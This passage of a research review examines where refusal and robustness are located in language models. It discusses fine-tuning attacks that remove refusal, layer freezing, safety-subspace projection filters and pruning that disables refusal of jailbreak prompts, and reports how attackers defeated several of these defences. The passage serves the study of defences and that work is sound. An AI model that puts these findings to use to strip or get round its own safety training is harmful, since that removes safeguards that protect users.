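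Refusal rates alone can't distinguish these cases, but two further experiments could. One is to freeze an equally large set of weights elsewhere in the network. If the original set contains the mechanism, freezing it should preserve refusal better than freezing the comparison set. The other is to ablate the components that fine-tuning changed. Refusal should return if those components form a new pathway that competes with refusal, but not if they are damaged parts of the original pathway.

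### Following the damage through the layers

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the first of these experiments and another that shows where the damage goes. The researchers trained LoRA adapters on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. After training on 100 examples, the models' refusal rates fell from over 90% to 6% or less.

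To locate the damage, they ran the original and the attacked model side by side on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the attacked model's entire residual stream with the original's, for the prompt and every token of the reply. In Llama-3.1-8B, this swap left the refusal rate at 5% or less at layer 12 but restored it to between 77% and 91% at layer 15. The attacked model could therefore still refuse if it received the original's activations at layer 15, even though the attack had also changed later layers.

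They then froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the attack. Because everything below layer 18 was frozen, those layers computed exactly what they had before on any given text, which Wei and colleagues' scattered freezing couldn't guarantee. Refusal still fell to 1% or less. In the other five models, each frozen up to its own transition depth, it fell to 4% or less.

When Lee and colleagues repeated the side-by-side patching on the restricted Llama model, refusal returned only at layer 27 or 28, so the damage had moved to layers that training could still change. Freezing only layers 0 to 5 had left the transition at layer 15, and freezing layers 0 to 23 moved it to layer 29 or 30.

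This rules out one version of the mistaken-location reading, in which the frozen layers changed unnoticed, but it doesn't show that a new route formed. In the original models that Lee and colleagues examined, ablating the refusal direction at the final layer alone eliminated refusal, so the late layers are part of the old route too. Training may have broken that route at a late point, which I think is at least as likely as a bypass.

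The attack also worked when it was limited to a few layers at either end of the network. Training only the bottom four layers reduced refusal to 32% or less in all six models, and training only the top four removed most refusals in five of them. As with the truthfulness edits at random attention heads, training one part of a network can change a behavior even if the behavior isn't located there.

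OLMo-2-13B was the exception. It still refused 57–69% of requests after an attack on its top four layers, and at least 90% when the attacker could change only the last layer.

Phrase matching understates how well the freezing worked. Across the six frozen models, Llama Guard rated 30% of replies safe even though they contained no standard refusal, compared with 7% after the unrestricted attack. Most of these replies were fluent, and two-thirds included a legal or ethical warning. One repeated a request to write a data-stealing program and added that this "is highly illegal and unethical". Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network had almost no such effect on the safety ratings, so the located layers did preserve some safe behavior.

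### Safety layers and the amount of harmful data

Other researchers have reported much better results from freezing. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) identified a short run of middle layers as crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. It first compared how the vectors for the two kinds of request varied across layers, then located the boundaries more precisely by rescaling the parameters and using the model's tendency to refuse harmless requests. Freezing these layers during fine-tuning preserved much more safety than full fine-tuning did.

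The bands are fairly narrow, at layers 6–12 of 32 in Llama-3-8B and 6–14 in Llama-2-7B. Lee and colleagues froze the published bands in four models and trained all other layers on 100 harmful examples. Refusal fell from over 92% to between 0% and 19%, and freezing an equally wide band higher up preserved about as much refusal. The original result came from fine-tuning on ordinary instructions or on data with a hidden trigger, so this finding does not contradict it. But the original result can't support a general claim that protecting these layers protects refusal.

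Freezing can work well when there is less harmful data. The table shows refusal rates after smaller attacks on five of Lee and colleagues' models. Each range covers up to three training runs. The last column gives the comparison missing from Wei and colleagues' table.

| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Located layers frozen | As many layers frozen at the other end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
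| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

In the first three models, the located layers protected refusal far better than the same number of layers elsewhere. In Yi, either set protected refusal, so the result gives little evidence about location. Llama's protection held at 10 harmful examples but had collapsed by 25.

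Lee and colleagues also mixed harmful examples into useful training data. With 5 harmful examples among 100, the frozen Llama model kept refusing 74–92% of harmful requests and still learned the useful task. With 15, it refused only 8–14%. An experimenter who tested only one amount could have concluded that the early layers hold refusal or that they have nothing to do with it, depending on the amount.

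### Projecting an update onto the alignment directions

A developer can also let training change every weight and then filter the changes. Several defenses of this kind assume that safety training moved the weights along a limited set of directions, a "safety subspace" that later training can avoid or a filter can isolate. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in three Qwen 2.5 models and two Llama models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

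They began with the alignment update, the difference between each weight matrix in the released chat model and in its base model. A singular value decomposition ranks the directions in this matrix by how much of the change lies along them. If the columns of Uₖ are the top k directions, the projection onto them is:

Pₖ = UₖUₖᵀ

They then fine-tuned the chat model on a new task. If Δ is the resulting weight change, PₖΔ is the part that lies along the alignment directions, and Δ − PₖΔ is the rest. The fraction of the update's energy in the first part is:

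E = ‖PₖΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries. In a two-dimensional example, let the top alignment direction be u = (0.8, 0.6) and the update be Δ = (5, 0). Then uᵀΔ is 4, so the projection keeps 4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (3.2, 2.4) and leaves (1.8, −2.4). The energy kept is 16/25, or 0.64.

Ponkshe and colleagues computed one update, which they called useful, from 20,000 mathematics problems and another from 4,000 harmful examples. Harmful training used the alignment directions no more than mathematics training did, which is evidence against those directions being specific to safety. The amount of energy kept rose in proportion to the number of directions for both updates, and random directions kept as much as the alignment directions.

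The directions did differ in their effect on behavior. Ponkshe and colleagues added only PₖΔ to the chat model, then measured the resulting model's accuracy on mathematics problems or had GPT-4o-mini grade the harmfulness of that model's replies from 1 to 5. The table shows how much of each update's full effect remained when they kept half the directions. I calculated the percentages from their scores. "Random" means directions picked at random from the alignment update.

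| Model | Mathematics, top half | Mathematics, random half | Harmfulness, top half | Harmfulness, random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29% | 0% | 44% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 43% | 56% | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 21% |

The top directions preserved more of both effects in every model. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along these directions has a large effect on behavior, whatever the training data. A second control, which used directions from a random matrix, gave results similar to those of the control in the table.

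The symmetry is looser than that conclusion suggests. In four of the five models, choosing the top directions over random ones helped the harmful update more than the mathematics update, and in Llama 2 the gap was large (31 points versus 10). I wouldn't put much weight on this, because the scores come from different scales and Qwen 7B's mathematics accuracy rose by only 7 points in total, so rounding alone could change its percentages considerably. Still, the results are consistent with the top directions modestly favoring the harmful update.

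The more practical test used a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. The researchers removed the part of the fine-tuning update that lay along the alignment directions, and both harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell. This lowered accuracy more than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, describe a similar trade-off between safety and task performance as a persistent problem for defenses applied during fine-tuning.

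In the two Qwen models that Ponkshe and colleagues checked, general knowledge scores hardly changed under any projection and refusals of harmless prompts stayed at 3–6%, so general damage doesn't explain these results. Restricting the projection to a single layer of the smallest Qwen model also failed to separate safety from utility at any of the ten layers they tried.

### Which updates share directions

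A safety subspace might exist outside the top alignment directions, so Ponkshe and colleagues also compared whole updates with each other. For two updates V and W, they took enough top directions from each to account for a chosen share of its energy. If the columns of Q_V and Q_W are these directions, the overlap is:

overlap = ‖Q_VᵀQ_W‖² / min(k_V, k_W)

Here k_V and k_W are the numbers of directions in the two sets. The overlap is 0 if the sets are perpendicular and 1 if the smaller set lies within the larger. For random directions in a space with d dimensions, the expected overlap is max(k_V, k_W)/d.

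When each update is represented by one direction, the overlap between two updates is the square of the cosine similarity between their directions. Suppose the alignment direction is (0.8, 0.6), the harmful direction is (1, 0) and the useful direction is (0.96, −0.28). The useful and harmful updates overlap by 0.92, the harmful and alignment updates by 0.64, and the useful and alignment updates by 0.36. Random directions in two dimensions overlap by 0.5 on average.

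Squaring removes the sign, so an update that exactly reversed the alignment update would still have an overlap of 1 with it. If harmful training worked by undoing safety training, the harmful and alignment updates should overlap most. In the main comparison, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most, as in the example. The harmful and alignment updates were not the closest pair in any layer of any model. The pattern also held in a small Llama model that the researchers had trained for safety by a different method.

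One possible explanation is that the useful and harmful updates started from the same chat model and used the same training settings, whereas the model's developers had produced the alignment update with their own methods. Ponkshe and colleagues' second comparison suggests this is not the full explanation. They trained base models only on safe answers, then fine-tuned the resulting models on mathematics or harmful examples. The useful and harmful updates again started from the same model, but this time the useful and safety updates overlapped most.

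All pairs of updates overlapped more than random directions would. The study lacks a baseline from two unrelated useful tasks, such as mathematics and translation. If the updates for those two tasks overlapped as much as the updates for mathematics and harmful answers, we would learn about fine-tuning in general from the overlap, but very little about safety.

### When filtering restores refusal

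Lee and colleagues found evidence that seems to favor a safety subspace. In Llama-3.1-8B, they tested a filter modeled on Safe LoRA, a defense that projects fine-tuning updates onto the alignment directions. The strongest version left only 8–17% of the update's size, so they compared it with shrinking the whole update by the same amount. After one ordinary attack, the projection restored refusal to 88–96%, compared with 48–78% for shrinking. After another, the figures were 80–94% and 28–70%.

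Lee and colleagues compared the part of the update along the alignment directions with a smaller copy of the whole update, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues compared it with parts of similar energy along random directions. A smaller copy keeps all the pieces of the update in proportion, and because those pieces work together, it may do more harm than almost any part of the same size. Lee and colleagues also tried a random subspace, which restored much less refusal, but it left 42–46% of the update's size. A random projection that left 8–17% would show whether the alignment directions themselves explain the result.

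Another filter removes the strongest directions of the fine-tuning update itself, regardless of alignment. After short attacks on attention weights, removing the top two directions restored refusal to 76–100% in four models, while removing two random ones never raised it above 26%. But longer training that also changed the MLPs reduced the average recovery in Llama to 34%, and an attacker who trained the adapter to spread its changes evenly over many directions reduced it to zero. How concentrated the harmful part of an update is evidently depends on the training, so it is poor evidence of how the original model stored refusal.

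How separable safety and utility appeared also depended on how Lee and colleagues measured utility. In adapters trained on a mixture of harmful and useful data, they removed the fewest directions needed to restore most refusals. On average, the filtered models kept 98% of the improvement in the probability they gave to reference answers, but only 28% of the improvement in how closely their own written answers matched the references.

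### A refusal direction in a shared space

Ponkshe and colleagues' last experiment appears to conflict with the evidence that one direction controls refusal. They recorded activations for math problems and for two sets of harmful prompts, and compared the strongest directions in each. The math directions overlapped with the harmful-prompt directions more than expected by chance, and sometimes more than the directions from the two harmful sets overlapped with each other.

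Both findings can be true because the overlap measure gives more weight to directions with large activations, and the difference that matters for refusal may be small. Suppose activations for harmful prompts lie near (10, 1) and those for harmless prompts near (10, −1). The main directions of the two groups overlap by 0.96, but the sign of the second number still separates the groups perfectly, and flipping it could change whether the model refuses. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions exist in a given model, but deny that this shows a stable set of directions that is specific to safety, survives fine-tuning, and can be edited without affecting what the model has learned.

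Where refusal appears to sit also depends on whether one looks at weights or at directions in activation space. Every attention module and MLP writes to the residual stream, so training can change the signal along a single refusal direction by adjusting weights in almost any layer. Refusal can therefore be concentrated in activation space while the weights that could disrupt it are spread across the whole network. That would explain why removing one direction suppresses refusal so reliably, and why freezing any one set of weights usually protects refusal only against small amounts of training.

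Ordinary training does not separate safety neurons from the neurons that support a model's general abilities, but developers might still create that separation. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tuning method that does this, with the aim of preserving safety when someone later fine-tunes the model for another task. To test whether the separation itself helps, one could give a second model the same safety training on neurons that support both safety and general abilities, then fine-tune both models on the same data.

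## Testing where robustness is located

For a language model, robustness can mean that it keeps refusing even when someone writes a prompt designed to make it comply. In research on image classifiers, robustness usually means that accuracy stays high when the inputs change, for example when photographs are blurry. A network can have either kind without the other, so each needs its own tests.

### A mechanism or a margin

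Robustness might not have a location. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal harm signal exceeds 4. An ordinary harmful request produces a signal of 10, and a hostile version of the same request produces 5, so the model refuses both. A lesion that lowers the signal by 2 reduces these to 8 and 3, so the model refuses only the ordinary request. A lesion that lowers it by 7 ends both refusals. This model's robustness is the margin by which the signal exceeds the threshold. Every component that contributes to the signal adds to that margin, and no part of the model is dedicated to resisting hostile prompts.

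Alternatively, a model might have a component that matters only for hostile prompts, perhaps because it detects manipulation and restores the harm signal. Removing that component would end refusals of hostile prompts and leave the signal for ordinary requests at 10. An experimenter couldn't distinguish this case from the smaller lesion above by refusal rates alone, because the model refuses an ordinary request whether the signal is 8 or 10. They would need to measure the signal itself, or the odds that a reply begins with a refusal.

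### Small lesions in Llama 2

Wei and colleagues gave each of their pruned Llama 2 models 100 harmful requests, both in their ordinary form and with hostile text added. In a third test, they sampled five replies to each request and counted a failure if any reply lacked a refusal. The table shows the share of requests that the models failed to refuse.

| Model | Weights removed | Ordinary | Hostile text | Any of five replies | Task accuracy |
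|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.46% | 6% | 94% | 84% | 0.55 |
| 7B | 0.86% | 6% | 97% | 89% | 0.58 |
| 7B | 2.41% | 92% | 97% | 95% | 0.51 |
| 13B | 0.66% | 30% | 82% | 83% | 0.60 |
| 13B | 0.93% | 16% | 92% | 91% | 0.60 |
| 13B | 1.72% | 96% | 98% | 92% | 0.54 |

Removing less than 1% of the weights left most ordinary refusals in place but nearly eliminated refusals of hostile prompts. Before pruning, the 13B model refused every request with hostile text added, while the 7B model already failed on some, so the 13B result is clearer.

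One shared mechanism can explain most of this pattern if refusing a hostile prompt demands more of it than refusing an ordinary one. Refusals of hostile prompts should then fail first as the lesion grows, and they do. A separate mechanism for robustness would be more plausible if another lesion ended ordinary refusals but spared refusals of hostile prompts. None of the lesions that Wei and colleagues list comes close to doing this.

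Two lesions of the 13B model fit this explanation less well. Removing 0.66% of the weights reduced ordinary refusals more than removing a different 0.93%, but reduced refusals of hostile prompts less. A single shared component can't produce this DD2 pattern if damage only ever lowers refusal. But the gaps are only 14 and 10 requests out of 100, and searching several lesions for such a pair may well turn one up by chance.

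The system prompt could also explain the crossover. Wei and colleagues included Llama 2's default system prompt only in the ordinary test. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama 2, the safety guidelines in that prompt still kept the model from giving most harmful answers. A lesion that weakened the model's response to those guidelines would therefore worsen only the ordinary score. This difference in system prompts probably also exaggerates the gap between ordinary and hostile prompts throughout the table. Testing the ordinary requests without the system prompt would show by how much.

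### Models before and after robustness training

Another test is to compare which parts of the network refusal depends on before and after robustness training. These should be much the same if the training widens a margin, but should include new parts if it builds a new mechanism.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-2-7B-chat with two versions trained to behave well despite disturbances to their activations. Training disturbed the input token vectors in one version and the residual stream at layer 4 in the other. The researchers removed each model's own refusal direction, then tested the models on 520 harmful requests. The original model still refused 20%, the version trained with input disturbances 38%, and the version trained with layer-4 disturbances 17%, which is too close to the original to count as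 a difference.

In all three versions of the model, the direction from layer 14 was the most effective one to remove, so the training had not moved refusal to a different depth. This is more consistent with a wider margin than with a new mechanism, at least for the version that improved. But the study covers only one model, and it measured resistance to ablation rather than to hostile prompts.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* tested hostile prompts. These prompts reduced the combined refusal scores of the eight highest-scoring attention heads, which suggests that they weaken the ordinary refusal mechanism. The researchers then trained four chat models on the models' own refusals of 256 harmful requests, switching off about half of the attention heads at random so that refusal could not depend entirely on a small group of heads. They also trained the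 models on harmless requests with every head active.

After this training, ablating heads damaged refusal much more gradually. The rate of harmful replies to hostile prompts fell from 38–100% to 0–21%, depending on the model and the attack, while the refusal rate on harmless prompts changed by less than 3 percentage points. Spreading refusal over more heads may have made it robust, but the main results compare the trained models only with the originals, so the extra refusal training could account for much of the improvement. Training another copy on the same data with all heads active would separate the two effects.

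Strengthening existing parts may also be enough to make a model more robust. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) located a safety circuit in each model, scaled its weights, and reported better safety under attack. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) found that the same model resists hostile prompts better in some operating states than in others, and that its activations shift along a refusal-related axis as its resistance changes. The axis predicts robustness, but the study does not establish causation. A margin would produce both results, though a separate mechanism could exist alongside it.

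### Retraining one part of an image classifier

The best-known evidence on the other kind of robustness comes from Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*. They took trained image classifiers, changed the images or the labels, and retrained one part of the network on a small amount of the new data while freezing the rest. Retraining the first block of layers worked best for corrupted images, and on one dataset it beat retraining the whole network by almost 3 points. When the labels changed, retraining the last layer worked best, including in a test where every label from 0 to 9 became 9 minus its old value.

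They also proved that the right layer can matter, using a network with two layers:

output = vᵀφ(Bx)

Here x is the input, B is the first layer, v is the last layer, and φ replaces negative numbers with zero. If a reversible corruption turns x into Ax, changing the first layer to BA⁻¹ undoes the corruption, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx. Changing the last layer may not help. For example, if B uses only the first of two pixels and the corruption swaps them, the last layer never receives the information it needs.

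Now suppose the inputs stay the same and every target output is multiplied by t. Changing the last layer to tv is enough to fit the new targets, but changing only the first layer may not be. If v is 1, the network can't produce a negative output, so no first layer can fit targets multiplied by −1.

In another experiment, the researchers added noise to the weights of one part of a classifier, then retrained each part in turn. The table shows the resulting accuracy in percent.

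| Part retrained | Noise in first block | Noise in second block | Noise in third block | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Second block | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
| Third block | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |
| Everything | 87.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 |

The first block and the last layer form a double dissociation, produced by selective training instead of selective damage. Retraining either one repairs noise in that part but does little for noise in the other. However, retraining the third block was as effective at repairing noise in the last layer as retraining the last layer itself, so a successful repair doesn't identify the part at fault. These experiments also show where a network can become robust to a change, but not where an already robust network keeps its robustness.

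Later work suggests that the best layers to train are not determined by the network alone. *A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation* (2024) found that they depend on the training loss as well as on the kind of change. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) used a diagnostic to choose three of a network's seven layer groups for retraining. The choice seemed to work until the study compared all 35 possible choices and found that it ranked 11th. All 35 results were within a fraction of a percentage point of one another, so the choice of groups made little difference in this network.

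### Scoring layers by their importance for robustness

Other researchers have tried to measure each layer's importance for robustness directly. *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks* (2019) reset one layer at a time to its weights from earlier in training and measured how much performance fell. Performance fell sharply for a few layers and hardly at all for many others.

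Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, adapted the idea to adversarial robustness, which is accuracy on images with tiny alterations designed to cause errors. If R(θ) is the loss on such images for a network with weights θ, the score of layer i is:

max [R(θ + Δ) − R(θ)], with ‖Δ‖ ≤ 0.1‖θᵢ‖

The change Δ affects only layer i and can be at most a tenth of the size of that layer's weights, so the score measures the most harm a small change to the layer can do. One classifier had about 54% accuracy on altered images. The worst change to one layer lowered that accuracy by 2.86 percentage points, while the worst change to another lowered it by 53.03 points, to almost zero.

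This large difference nearly disappeared in ordinary training. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the low-scoring layer on unaltered images, accuracy on altered images was 53.65%, compared with 52.48% for the high-scoring layer. Even this gap may be inflated, because the two figures weren't selected by the same rule. The 53.65% comes from a blend of old and new weights, chosen so that robustness fell by no more than 0.1 points, and the 52.48% is below that limit. The same problem affects their finding that fine-tuning several low-scoring layers together reduced robustness by about a point, which might otherwise suggest that those layers can compensate for one another.

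The score also doesn't show whether a layer is dedicated to robustness. A change that ruins accuracy on altered images may ruin it on ordinary images too, so researchers would need to report both accuracies.

*How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* (2024) found that adversarial training, which uses altered images as training examples, made networks depend more on their early layers. The effect grew with the size of the alterations, but the last stage barely changed. In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025), neutralizing the effects of altered images at the first layer alone restored high accuracy, but doing so only in late layers did not. This result is weaker evidence of where robustness is located, because stopping a disturbance where it enters should help regardless of which layers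 make the network robust.

### Thin evidence from language models

Far less evidence exists for language models, and some of it conflicts with the results for images. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) gave models text with typos, scanning errors and similar noise. For each layer, they measured how much the noise changed the activations, how often copying in the activations from the clean text restored a correct answer, and how much an adapter trained around that layer improved accuracy.

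The three measures pointed to different layers. In the two models where patching worked reliably, the layers that the noise changed most tended to be the ones where patching helped least, with correlations of −0.72 to −0.88. But neighboring layers behave so similarly that each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent observations.

On math problems with typos, adapters in the early and middle layers lowered accuracy by up to 7.8 points in the three models with usable results, while adapters in the deepest layers raised it by 0.2 to 1.1 points. The harm was much smaller on multiple-choice questions. The math results differ from the image results, which would suggest training early layers because typos are a change in the input.

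Labiosa and colleagues point out that patching supplies the exact clean activations, whereas an adapter has to learn a correction and applies it to every input, including clean ones. An early adapter also disturbs all later layers. The training settings may also be part of the cause. In a fourth model, Mistral, every adapter did harm at the shared learning rate, but one did no harm after the researchers retrained it at a lower rate.

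*Decomposed Trust* (2025) scores each layer of a language model by how much the layer's estimated influence on the loss changes between clean and adversarial text. A high score is ambiguous, because the layer might be correcting the disturbance or passing it on. The choice of measure also matters. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compared the effects of different disturbances on language models and found that their ranking depended on the metric and was only partly consistent across models.

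The most controlled comparison before and after training uses a very small model and a task unrelated to safety. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) trained two copies of GPT-2 Small on the same text, one of them with adversarial disturbances to its token vectors. Both copies still completed sentences with the right name over 99% of the time. Elimadi then counted how many connections between components each copy needed to reproduce a given share of its normal performance.

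| Share of performance reproduced | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Whether adversarial training made the mechanism more compact therefore depends on how much of the behavior the circuit has to reproduce. The comparison also used only undisturbed sentences, so it shows how training changed the way the model performs the task, but not which connections protect its performance when sentences are disturbed. Researchers could look for these by ablating the connections that only the robust copy relies on, then testing whether that copy still completes ordinary sentences but fails on disturbed ones.
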